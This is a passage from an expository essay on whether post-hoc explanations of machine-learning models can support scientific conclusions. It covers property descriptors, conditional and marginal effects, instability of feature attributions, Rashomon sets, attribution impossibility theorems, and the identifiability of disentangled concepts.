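One might also argue that scientists don't need to see inside a process that has proved dependable, much as most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes Juan Durán's version of this view, computational reliabilism. On this view, scientists can be justified in believing the results of an algorithm they cannot follow if there are enough signs that it is dependable, such as sound design and maintenance, the use of scientific theory and expert judgement, and acceptance by scientific communities.

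Oh and Jin agree about predictions. If a model has forecast floods well for years, people have good reason to believe its next forecast. But that record only shows how well the forecasts matched the floods, so it cannot justify a belief about how floods come about. For that, a reliabilist could reasonably ask for a record of how often a given method of explaining models has led to true claims about causes or mechanisms. Researchers can start one by explaining models of systems they already understand, such as the orbits of planets.

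In the 2024 paper, Oh was much more favourable to explaining models after training, and argued that scientists can learn from imperfect explanations if they state the limits and test the results. The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, in which networks classified images of pancreas tissue. Ideas about the disease have centred on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue. The researchers also used the explanations to choose features to measure directly, such as the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that make hormones. This distance was shorter in people with diabetes, in an analysis that controlled for age, sex and body mass index.

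This fits the later argument quite well. Anyone can measure the distance without using the network, so the association no longer depends on whether the explanation was faithful. The suggestion that fat cells affect the islets by releasing substances nearby is still only a how-possibly explanation. Oh and Jin are stricter on one point, saying that a description of a model doesn't count even as a candidate hypothesis unless it is placed against existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or can be tested. This is a low bar, since any one of these is enough and a clear claim about the world can usually be tested somehow.

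Oh also compares explanations with the idealised models scientists use, which leave out friction or treat a planet as a point and still teach people a great deal. Knoks and Raleigh (2025) discuss the same comparison in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that explanations leave things out. But an astronomer who treats a planet as a point is simplifying the planet, while a saliency map simplifies the network, so the comparison does not show that what people learn about the network is also true of the world.

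### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known source of that complaint. As Oh recounts, she objects that an explanation added after training only approximates the model, so it may be incomplete or wrong. She proposes building models that people can read directly. This removes g* from the chain, because the model is then its own explanation.

Being able to read a model in full does not affect the link between the model and the world. Caruana and colleagues used a model that doctors could read in full, and it still showed an apparent benefit of asthma. Rudin may well agree, since Boge and Mosig quote her as saying that "explanation" in this field concerns "how a model works, as opposed to an explanation of how the world works".

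A readable model still has the advantage that if it leads to a strange lesson, the reader can look for the reason in the data or the world without wondering whether an explanation misdescribed the model. When a readable model predicts as well as a network, someone who wants to learn from the model has little reason to choose the network. Caruana's readable model, for example, predicted as well as a random forest. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that it would be good to use readable models whenever possible, but they think some phenomena are too complicated or too poorly understood for anyone to write down a readable model that fits. A model that fits badly can mislead people however clear it is.

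### What the whole model estimates

For those phenomena, Freiesleben and colleagues propose a way to learn from a network without finding a meaning for its parts. They call a model elementwise representational if each of its parts stands for something, as the symbols in Newton's law of gravitation stand for quantities such as mass and distance. The linear formula for Portuguese students is another example. Because its slope of 0.77 has a meaning, a researcher can give a margin of error for it (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91).

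They also trained a three-layer neural network to predict mathematics grades. Its average squared error on test data was 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the formula. This means a typical error of about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 4 for the formula. The formula uses only the Portuguese grade, while the network uses everything in the records, including age and parents' education, so this is not a fair comparison of the two types of model. Unlike the formula, the network has no slope to read. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

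The network as a whole can still represent something, and the error that training tries to reduce determines what. Write P(Y | X) for the distribution of outcomes Y among cases with the same inputs X. If training penalises squared error, the best possible model m gives the average outcome for each set of inputs:

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

If training penalises the absolute error, the best model predicts the median instead of the mean. Suppose three students have identical records and get 6, 10 and 17 in mathematics. The best prediction for all three is 11 under squared error and 10 under absolute error. When a model sorts cases into classes and every mistake counts equally, the best model predicts the most probable class.

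An accurate network estimates some feature of P(Y | X), regardless of how it works internally. If the data are sound, P(Y | X) is a property of the phenomenon, so a suitable summary of the network answers questions about the phenomenon. Freiesleben and colleagues call such summaries property descriptors. This is compatible with Oh and Jin's argument, because they explicitly exclude "merely predictive regularities" from what they mean by structure. A scientist can use a property descriptor to defend claims about association, but not claims about mechanism.

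### From a question to an answer with a margin of error

Freiesleben and colleagues describe five steps and illustrate them with an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their math skills.

She first makes the question exact by asking for the expected mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade, E[Y | X_p = x_p], where X_p is the Portuguese grade.

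She then checks that a perfect model could answer it. A perfect network would give the expected grade for a complete student record, but her question mentions only one item in the record. She can get from one to the other by averaging over the remaining items, as long as she uses the values they take among students who have that Portuguese grade:

E[Y | X_p = x_p] = E[m(X) | X_p = x_p]

She could not answer some questions even with a perfect network of this kind. For example, she could not in general learn from it whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades, because P(Y | X) only describes students as they are.

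In the third step Laura replaces the perfect model m with her trained network m̂. The result is the conditional partial dependence plot, or cPDP:

cPDP(x_p) = E[m̂(X) | X_p = x_p]

A property descriptor must also be continuous, meaning that a small change in the model makes only a small change in the answer. Otherwise the descriptor could give a badly wrong answer even when the model is nearly perfect.

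The fourth step is to estimate this average from actual records. If four students got 12 in Portuguese, and the network predicts mathematics grades of 9, 11, 12 and 12 for them, the height of the plot at 12 is their average, 11. Some grades are rare, so Laura adds six copies of each record with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. She justifies this by arguing that teachers mark inconsistently and students' performance varies from day to day. If she is wrong, some copies describe students who could not exist. In her plot, the predicted mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17.

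Last, Laura works out how far to trust the plot. It can be wrong because the trained network differs from the perfect one (model error), or because she averaged over a limited set of records (estimation error). She can gauge both by retraining the network and recomputing the curve with other samples, then seeing how much the curve changes. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network. The 95% band is narrow between 8 and 17 and wide on either side, where there are few students, so she shouldn't conclude that the relationship flattens out there.

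The band depends on the assumption that training produces the perfect model on average, which Laura can't test. If the training method always pulled extreme grades towards the middle, every network would share the error, and she would get a narrow band around the wrong curve.

Laura's question was simple enough that she could have answered it without the network, by averaging the students' real mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when a more dependable method is available. They think models are most useful when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, because the model can then estimate the missing outcomes. Other property descriptors address questions that are harder to answer by averaging, such as how much worse the predictions would be if one knew everything about a student except the Portuguese grade.

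The method requires inputs that mean something on their own. Doctors ask about tumours, but the inputs to an image model are single pixels, and Freiesleben and colleagues admit that translating between the two is notoriously difficult. The method therefore works best for tables of named measurements, and researchers often can't complete even the first step for images, sound and video.

### Conditional and marginal effects

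The cPDP is conditional because its value at 12 comes from students whose Portuguese grade is 12. A marginal plot instead sets every student's Portuguese grade to 12, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the predictions. This can create records that no real student could have. The model's predictions for these records may interest an auditor, but not a scientist who wants to learn about real students.

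The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose X₁ is the temperature in a greenhouse and X₂ is the reading on a perfectly accurate thermometer, so X₂ = X₁ every day. The plants grow Y = X₁ + noise millimetres per day. Three models predict their growth: one outputs X₁, another outputs X₂, and the last outputs the average of the two. The inputs are always equal, so the models make identical predictions and are equally accurate.

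In this example, the average temperature is 20 degrees. To find the marginal effect of temperature, we set X₁ to 25 on every day and leave the thermometer readings, which average 20, unchanged. The average prediction is then 25 for the model that uses temperature, 20 for the one that uses the reading, and 22.5 for the one that uses both. With X₁ set to 20, all three predict 20 on average, so each extra degree adds 1, 0 and 0.5 to their predictions, respectively. To find the conditional effect, we look only at days when the temperature really is 25. The thermometer also shows 25 on those days, so all three models predict 25, and the effect is 1 for each.

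| Model's output | Marginal effect of temperature | Conditional effect of temperature | Marginal effect of reading | Conditional effect of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The marginal effects describe the models correctly, since one of them does not use the temperature. They differ because they depend on what each model predicts when the thermometer is wrong, and the data contain no such days. The conditional effect of temperature is the same for each model and is a true association. On days that are one degree warmer, the plants grow one millimetre more on average.

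The conditional effect of the thermometer reading is also 1. This is equally true as a statement about association, but warming the thermometer with your hand won't make the plants grow. The conditional effect is 1 even for the model that doesn't use the reading, so it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what that model depends on. So the summary that reveals less about how the model works may be better for learning about associations.

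The thermometer reading plays the same role as the patient's position in Oh and Jin's example, and warming the thermometer by hand corresponds to creating the sick patient in a healthy patient's position. Inputs are seldom exactly equal in practice, but many are nearly equal, and equally accurate models can then divide the credit between them in very different ways.

### What causal claims need

Laura might ask whether students who are good at Portuguese tend to be good at mathematics, whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades, or whether one particular student would have done better in mathematics if she had been tutored in Portuguese as a small child. Freiesleben and colleagues place these questions on the three rungs of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation: association, intervention and counterfactuals. An ordinary predictive model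 represents only associations, so explaining it does not answer the second or third question.

Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, follows Pearl in saying that researchers also need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to what it affects. Then they estimate the strength of the arrows. They need the graph first because the same data give different effects under different graphs. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together. If warm weather causes both in the graph, it is a confounder, and researchers should hold it fixed by comparing days with the same weather. They should not hold a collider fixed, which is a variable that both of the others influence. In the earlier example, clinic attendance was a collider for diseases X and Y, so looking only at people who attended made two unrelated diseases seem connected.

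Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the marginal plot shows the causal effect of an input if the model is perfect and the other inputs meet Pearl's back-door criterion in the causal graph. Roughly, the other inputs must include enough variables to account for the confounding and none that the input itself affects. Temperature is the only confounder for the thermometer reading and is among the inputs, so the criterion is met. Yet the marginal effects of the reading are 0, 1 and 0.5, while its true causal effect is 0. Researchers would need days on which the two inputs differ to separate their effects, and there are none. The model that uses only the temperature gives the right answer, but its accuracy is no reason to prefer it.

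Machine learning can also help find the graph. In one approach that Buijsman describes, researchers start by connecting every variable to every other, then remove the connection between any two that are independent once other variables are taken into account. To test for this independence, they can generate artificial samples in which the two variables are independent in this sense and train a classifier to tell these from the real samples. If it can't, the variables are probably independent in reality too. But this approach may leave the direction of some arrows undecided, and with only two variables no such test can show which one causes the other. Other methods look for the graph that best fits the data. They give every arrow a direction, but with no guarantee that any of the arrows is correct.

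An ordinary predictive network cannot identify causes the way a purpose-built causal model can. Newer techniques extract a causal graph from a predictive network after training, and Buijsman regards the results as candidate causal explanations. He expects many of them to be wrong, because they will often fail to account for confounders and colliders, and because networks tend to violate physical laws such as the conservation of energy. Even a highly accurate network can have these problems. To find out whether an arrow in the graph represents a real causal relationship, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see what happens, or defend assumptions about everything else that could have produced the association.

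## Whether the explanation survives a change of model, method or sample

Laura tested how reliable her curve was by retraining the network on other samples. This kind of test works even when nobody knows the right answer, because researchers only have to repeat the analysis with a different model, method or sample and compare the results. Most published explanations rank features by importance instead of drawing a curve, so researchers usually check whether the same features rank highest each time. A lesson that survives one of these changes may not survive another.

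| What changes | What stays the same | What researchers compare | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample, or the random choices in training | Type of model, explanation method | Rankings from repeated runs | Overlap of the top features |
| The model, among equally accurate ones | Data, explanation method | Importance of a feature in each model | Range or distribution of its importance |
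| The explanation method | Data, model | Rankings from each method | Overlap of the top features |

### A new sample or training run

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, used 13 datasets for classification and 13 for regression (predicting a number). One dataset had 71 samples with 4,088 genetic measurements each, while others had tens of thousands of cases. The team trained linear models, decision trees, random forests and small neural networks. Some of these models have built-in importance scores, such as the weights in a linear formula. The team also used attribution methods, including permutation, which scrambles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become, and Shapley values, which credit each feature with what it adds to a prediction, averaged over the combinations of other features it could join.

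They split each dataset at random 100 times, trained on 70% of the cases each time, and compared the ten top-ranked features. Their main statistic was average overlap. If A_d and B_d are the top d features in two rankings, the average overlap of the top k is

AO = (1/k) × Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, summed over d = 1, ..., k

Suppose the top three proteins are P, Q, R in one run and Q, P, S in another, in those orders. The two lists share none of the top one, all of the top two and two-thirds of the top three, so the average overlap is the mean of 0, 1 and 2/3, or 0.56. If the second run had given P, Q, S, it would be 0.89. Jaccard similarity, a simpler statistic, divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either. It ignores order, so it is 0.5 in both cases.

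The rankings were often unstable, and a method that did well on one dataset could do badly on another. A linear classifier scored 0.81 on gene activity in tumours but 0.22 on another genetic dataset, where permutation with a random forest scored above 0.9 and every other method below 0.3. On average, random forests gave the most stable rankings, and Shapley values and the neural network methods the least stable. Simple models, which people often recommend because they are easy to read, were not consistently more stable than complicated ones.

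The team trained the neural networks for classification on only two passes through the data, which may partly explain why their rankings changed so much. Average overlap also isn't corrected for chance. Two random rankings of p features have an expected overlap of 5.5/p in their top ten, which is 0.34 for a dataset of beans with 16 features and almost zero for the tumour data with 13,244. A score of 0.3 would therefore be no better than chance for the beans but far above it for the tumours. Rankings were more stable in regression than in classification, but several of the regression datasets had 13 features or fewer, so chance may explain some of the difference. Finally, any two of the training sets shared about 70% of their cases, so a completely new sample would probably have given lower scores.

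Gan and colleagues also asked whether more accurate models give more stable rankings. Within a dataset, the more accurate methods had significantly different stability in only two of the 13 classification datasets and two of the 13 regression datasets. When the team followed each method across datasets, they found no significant relationship, and they concluded that accuracy and stability are not associated. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because 13 datasets are few, and in regression every method's stability seemed to rise with its accuracy. But the results do show that a researcher still needs to check stability when her model predicts well. On five of the classification datasets, methods with similar accuracy differed greatly in stability.

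### Equally accurate models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why equally accurate models can differ so much. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on unseen cases from the same source, much as a set of equations with too many unknowns can have many solutions. Which model it returns can depend on something arbitrary, such as a neural network's random seed, the number used to generate its starting parameters and other random choices.

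To detect the problem, they retrained a system with only such a choice changed and gave the resulting models a stress test. Some stress tests compare performance across groups of people, some use data from a different source or instrument, and some alter a single case to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. They did this for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and in every field, models that were equally good on the ordinary test performed differently on stress tests. They compared the models' predictions, not explanations of them. Still, two models that respond differently to the same new cases must use their inputs differently, so a correct explanation of one may be wrong about the other. Sparse autoencoder features can also differ between runs.

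Retraining does not expose every fault. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model for those pictures has to use it. A researcher who retrained the network a hundred times would probably find that it relied on the ink every time.

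Instead of retraining and hoping to see enough variety, one can try to examine all the good models. People call these the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a class of models F, such as all small decision trees, it is

R = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + ε}

where ε is how much worse than the best a model may be. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study how much the models in such a class rely on a feature, and report the range from the lowest reliance to the highest. Suppose the best tree misdiagnoses 10% of patients and we accept any tree that misdiagnoses up to 11%. If scrambling protein P adds between 4 and 9 percentage points to the error, depending on the tree, then every good tree needs P. If scrambling protein Q adds between 0 and 6 points, some good trees manage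 without it. Both conclusions depend on ε and on the class. "Every good tree needs P" leaves open whether a good neural network does.

The range can itself be unreliable. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) took 124 cases from an artificial problem and made 500 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing cases from the original at random, with repeats allowed). The number of good models in each dataset varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one dataset, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so a researcher with only that dataset would have concluded that the feature was essential.

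Their remedy is to combine both kinds of variation. For each dataset they work out the share of good models in which feature j has an importance of at most k, then average these shares over all B datasets:

RID_j(k) = (1/B) × Σ (good models with importance of j ≤ k) / (all good models)

If 2 of 10 good models meet the condition in one dataset and 6,000 of 10,000 do in another, the shares are 0.2 and 0.6, and their average is 0.4. Pooling all the models would instead give a share of about 0.6, because almost all of them come from the second dataset.

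Donnelly and colleagues used this method on human T cells and found that LINC00486, a gene no one had studied in connection with HIV, was important for predicting how much HIV RNA the cells produced. This is a better hypothesis than one from a single model. However, all the resampled datasets came from the same original data, so any fault in how the laboratory measured the cells would affect all of them. To draw conclusions about the real process, the method also has to assume that models close to that process in accuracy depend on each feature about as much as the process does. That assumption fails when two inputs always vary together. The calculation is also feasible only for fairly simple models, and at the time, decision trees were the only nonlinear class for which researchers had code to list the full Rashomon set.

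*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, gives a short proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and free of ties when two features are strongly correlated and equally useful. Depending on the seed, training may produce a model that relies more on the first feature or one that relies more on the second. A ranking that describes each model correctly must then change with the seed, and one that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models unless it leaves the two features tied. The paper reports unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

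They recommend averaging the scores of many models and accepting ties. If Δ is the average gap between the scores of two features, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from run to run, the number of models needed is

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

With a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, this gives 17 models, which keeps the chance of getting the order wrong to about 5% if the gaps are roughly normally distributed. Halving the gap quadruples the number of models needed, and if the gap is zero, no number is enough. Averaging makes the ranking stable but not necessarily true of the world. In the greenhouse, it would reliably give the temperature and the thermometer reading equal credit, although only the temperature makes the plants grow.

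### Different explanations of the same model

In the classification part of Gan's study, rankings from different methods usually had an average overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3. Many of these comparisons changed the model as well as the explanation method. For example, two linear classifiers gave the same label to 92% of test cases, but their rankings overlapped by 0.34. Isolating the effect of the explanation method requires holding the model fixed. Rankings from two attribution methods applied to the same kind of neural network overlapped by 0.6, much higher than most, but this is only one pair.

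Other researchers have compared SHAP, the most popular way to compute Shapley values for a model, with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around one case. LIME is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used for the wolves and huskies. In some of these studies, the two methods rarely agreed, according to *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025). Neither is necessarily wrong, because they may measure different things, as marginal and conditional effects do, and then their results should differ. But readers can be misled if they take a score to measure something that the method doesn't.

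Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how bad this can get. Their theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature on the way from a baseline case to the actual one. Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores φ_j for a case x add up to the difference between its output and the average output for the baseline cases:

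Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Both methods are also linear. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as a proof that a method cannot be both complete and linear, but SHAP is both. They also use "complete" in a different sense, to mean that a ranking has no ties.

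The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose two models predict the chance of recovery from the dose of a drug, and the baseline is 0 mg. In the first, the chance rises steadily from 20% at 0 mg to 60% at 10 mg and keeps rising. In the second, it rises from 20% at 0 mg to a peak of 80% at 8 mg, then falls to 60% at 10 mg and keeps falling. For a patient on 10 mg, any complete method gives the dose a score of 60 − 20 = 40 points in both models. The first model predicts better results from a slightly higher dose and the second predicts worse, but a doctor can't tell from the score which model she has.

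Under the theorem, this can happen at any case, for any feature and any score. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, that some baseline cases lie outside the region in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, to include functions made of a few straight pieces. If a reader uses only the score to decide whether the output rises or falls, her lowest chance of being right over all the models whose output rises and her lowest chance over all those whose output falls cannot add up to more than 1, the total she would get by tossing a coin.

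This is a worst case, and training might not produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For individual cases, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere, both at predicting the direction of the change and at finding which features mattered. LIME and the plain gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images every method was close to guessing, but that test looked at single pixels, and few people would draw a lesson from one pixel.

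The theorem still allows many questions about a model to be answered. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, one can choose a specific question and run the model on many altered inputs to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would find over 90% of the models that are sensitive to a small change in ten features, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits questions about only a few features.

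The two drug models have the same score, so the result would look stable, but they support opposite lessons about raising the dose. Models that behave identically around the case can also have different scores. Someone who wants to know whether a lesson is reliable should compare what the models do in the situation the lesson is about, as well as their scores.

### Agreement as evidence

Scientists often trust a result more when several methods lead to it. Schuster and Boge quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". This reasoning depends on the methods being independent. Suppose two methods each try to identify which of 20 features a model relies on most, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 features, both methods will be right 49% of the time and will choose the same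 wrong feature only about 0.5% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time, the same as either method alone.

In their usual forms, the attribution methods permutation and SHAP can both create the same sort of impossible records as a marginal plot, so they can mislead a reader in the same way. In Gan's study, the closest agreement was mostly between related methods, such as two tree-based methods. They may agree because they share strengths or because they share errors, and the agreement doesn't show which.

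Schuster and Boge propose two criteria that are meant to catch empty agreement. The first applies to each method alone. It should give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for different ones. With z for a case together with its output, X(z) for its explanation and d and d′ for measures of distance, this becomes

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ
if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

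Researchers have to choose thresholds that suit the problem, and may allow exceptions, since a model can give two patients different outputs for much the same reason. Only methods that pass should go on to the second criterion, which compares methods with the same purpose. These methods should agree when they explain the same case or model, but not when one is explaining something quite different.

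The most important requirement is that a method give different explanations for different things. Two methods that highlighted the middle of every picture would be perfectly stable and would always agree, but they would fail this requirement. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which several kinds of saliency map looked strikingly similar for a trained network and for one whose parameters were still random. In an example from Rudin, the maps for two completely different predictions were nearly the same. Methods can also give different explanations when they should give the same one. Some saliency maps changed when researchers shifted all the inputs by a constant, although the network's predictions stayed the same.

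Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing two models' outputs will usually show how similar the models are, although they also allow for measures of the models' internals. This part of the proposal seems wrong for learning about the world, because equally accurate models can give nearly the same outputs while relying on different inputs. A method that correctly reported this difference would break the rule that similar models get similar explanations, while a method that left it out would follow the rule.

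The proposal is also purely conceptual. The paper says that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that researchers still have to find out how often explanations that meet both criteria are right. Even if they were always right, they would be right about the model, not necessarily about the world. In the storage-time example, all faithful methods should identify the protein that decays, but their agreement would be no evidence about Alzheimer's disease.

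Reliability tests are better at undermining a claim than at establishing one. If the protein ranked most important changes whenever researchers retrain the model, they have no reason to prefer one run's answer to another's, and the claim that any one protein matters most loses its support. That claim could still be true, and the results may still support a weaker one, such as that at least one of two closely related proteins matters. If the same protein ranks first every time, the researchers can rule out an accident of the sample or the random seed, but not an error that every run repeats. For example, Gan and colleagues divided 236 bees into nine groups using a method that sorts cases without labels. Different subsamples produced almost identical groups, with an agreement of 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The agreement between those groups and the bees' actual species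 was 0.472.

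## Separating the concepts inside a model

A ranking of blood proteins is easy to read because every input has a name. A pixel has none, so a person who wants to learn from an image model has to look for concepts in its activations, and she has to find them one at a time. Suppose a network predicts a disease from tissue slides, and one of its internal features is

u = inflammation + storage time

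A slide with a high u may show inflamed tissue or healthy tissue that has been stored for years. If the network predicts the disease whenever u is high, a researcher who studies u can't tell whether inflammation or storage matters. She may also look at ten slides with a high u, notice that most of them are inflamed, and name the feature "inflammation", a convincing name that would teach her something false.

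Concepts are hard to separate by looking at single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One unit, for example, responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons back to work from 1981. One likely cause is superposition. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons if it gives them directions that overlap slightly. Freiesleben and colleagues add that changing a unit that seems to stand for a concept often doesn't affect the prediction as expected, and they call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise".

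It is also hard to decide whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, from faceted ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. A neuron for knives, forks and spoons is faceted because they are all cutlery, while a neuron for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper acknowledges that this definition is subjective. That makes it harder to find a concept in M − H, because a neuron for the concept could look polysemantic to people who lack it. For example, a neuron that responded to bats, whales and mice would have looked polysemantic before people had the concept of a mammal.

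### Why the data alone do not fix the concepts

Perhaps a better method could find the separate causes just by studying enough data. A short calculation shows why this can fail. Take a collection of leaf pictures that differ only in size, z₁, and darkness, z₂. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other quantities:

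w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variance of each is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0, and for normal variables combined in this way, zero covariance means independence. So w₁ and w₂ are also two independent standard normal factors. If x = g(z₁, z₂) is the rule that turns size and darkness into a picture, the same pictures come from

x = g((w₁ + w₂)/√2, (w₁ − w₂)/√2)

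Both descriptions produce the same pictures equally often, so no number of pictures can favour one of them. A botanist would have a strong preference, though:

| Leaf | z₁ (size) | z₂ (darkness) | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and dark | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Average size, dark | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Large, average darkness | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Shrinking the large dark leaf to average size changes one z but both w's. Someone who learned the w's could describe the leaves completely without having the concept of size or darkness. The w's come from turning the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them, and turning them by any other angle would give an equally complete description.

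This might look like a quirk of the bell curve. If size and darkness were uniform, with every value in a range equally likely, the leaves would fill a square on a graph, and turning the square would produce a visibly different shape. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is general. Let z have at least two factors, with a density that is the product of the factors' own densities, p(z) = Π p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z onto itself, such that

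∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every u
P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones, so the two sets are completely entangled. The condition on the probabilities means that the new factors have the same distribution as the old. For the uniform leaves, one can get such an f by stretching each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotating the axes, and squeezing the results back into the original range. A method that uses only the pictures can't determine which set of factors produced them, so its output is entangled with at least one of the two sets. The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

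They allow that separation may still be possible in practice, because a method's built-in preferences may happen to suit the data. To test whether existing methods have such preferences, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of pictures whose true factors they knew. They used six methods, with six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and its setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed.

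They also tried to pick out the good models. When they used the true factors to choose a setting and retrained with another seed, the new model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time on the same data and the same measure of separation. On different data this fell to 59.3%, not much better than chance. Scores that don't require the true factors didn't help either. So even if a training run separated the factors well, someone looking for an unknown concept couldn't tell which run it was.

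### What can fix them

Additional information can rule out the wrong descriptions. The simplest kind is labels. If someone measures the leaves in a few hundred pictures, w₁ will match the measurements less well than z₁. Weaker information can also help, such as knowing that two pictures show leaves of the same size.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) uses an extra variable, such as the time of each observation. Suppose that leaf size has a variance of 4 and darkness a variance of 1 in spring, and that these variances are swapped in autumn. The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in spring and −1.5 in autumn. These cancel out over the two seasons together, but within each season the w's are dependent while the z's are independent. A method that requires independence within every season will therefore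 reject the w's. Hyvärinen and colleagues train a network to tell real pairs of observation and time from pairs in which the times have been shuffled, and prove that this can recover the factors under suitable conditions.

An experimenter can get the same kind of information by intervening. If she grows leaves that all have size 0, then w₁ = z₂/√2 and w₂ = −z₂/√2, so each is the negative of the other and they can't be separate factors. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022) prove in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that perfect interventions, which set a factor to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes, identify the factors up to their order and scale. The method would return size in unknown units, and a person would still have to recognise it as size. With imperfect interventions, each recovered factor may remain mixed with a few others.

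Researchers without labels, times or interventions can make assumptions instead. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts how the factors combine to produce the data. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that neurons can't have negative activity and that activity uses energy, and proves that the best arrangement then has neurons that each match one factor. The first of these assumptions could help because w₂ is negative whenever z₂ is larger than z₁, even if z₁ and z₂ are never negative, so a neuron could not represent w₂. The proof requires enough neurons for all the factors, and with too few, the factors are spread over many neurons. Results like these show that separation is possible if the assumptions hold, but researchers still have to find out whether they hold for the phenomenon they are studying.

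Separating the factors does not guarantee that people can use them to predict what an intervention will do. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which one can identify two factors up to order and scale, but the causal model connecting them is still not valid for interventions. Making it valid requires further assumptions.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples

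A researcher can find a network's concept vector for rocks by training a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for pictures with rocks from those for pictures without rocks. The concept vector **v** is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. If moving the activations along **v** raises the network's score for "quarry", the researcher concludes that the network uses rocks to recognise quarries.

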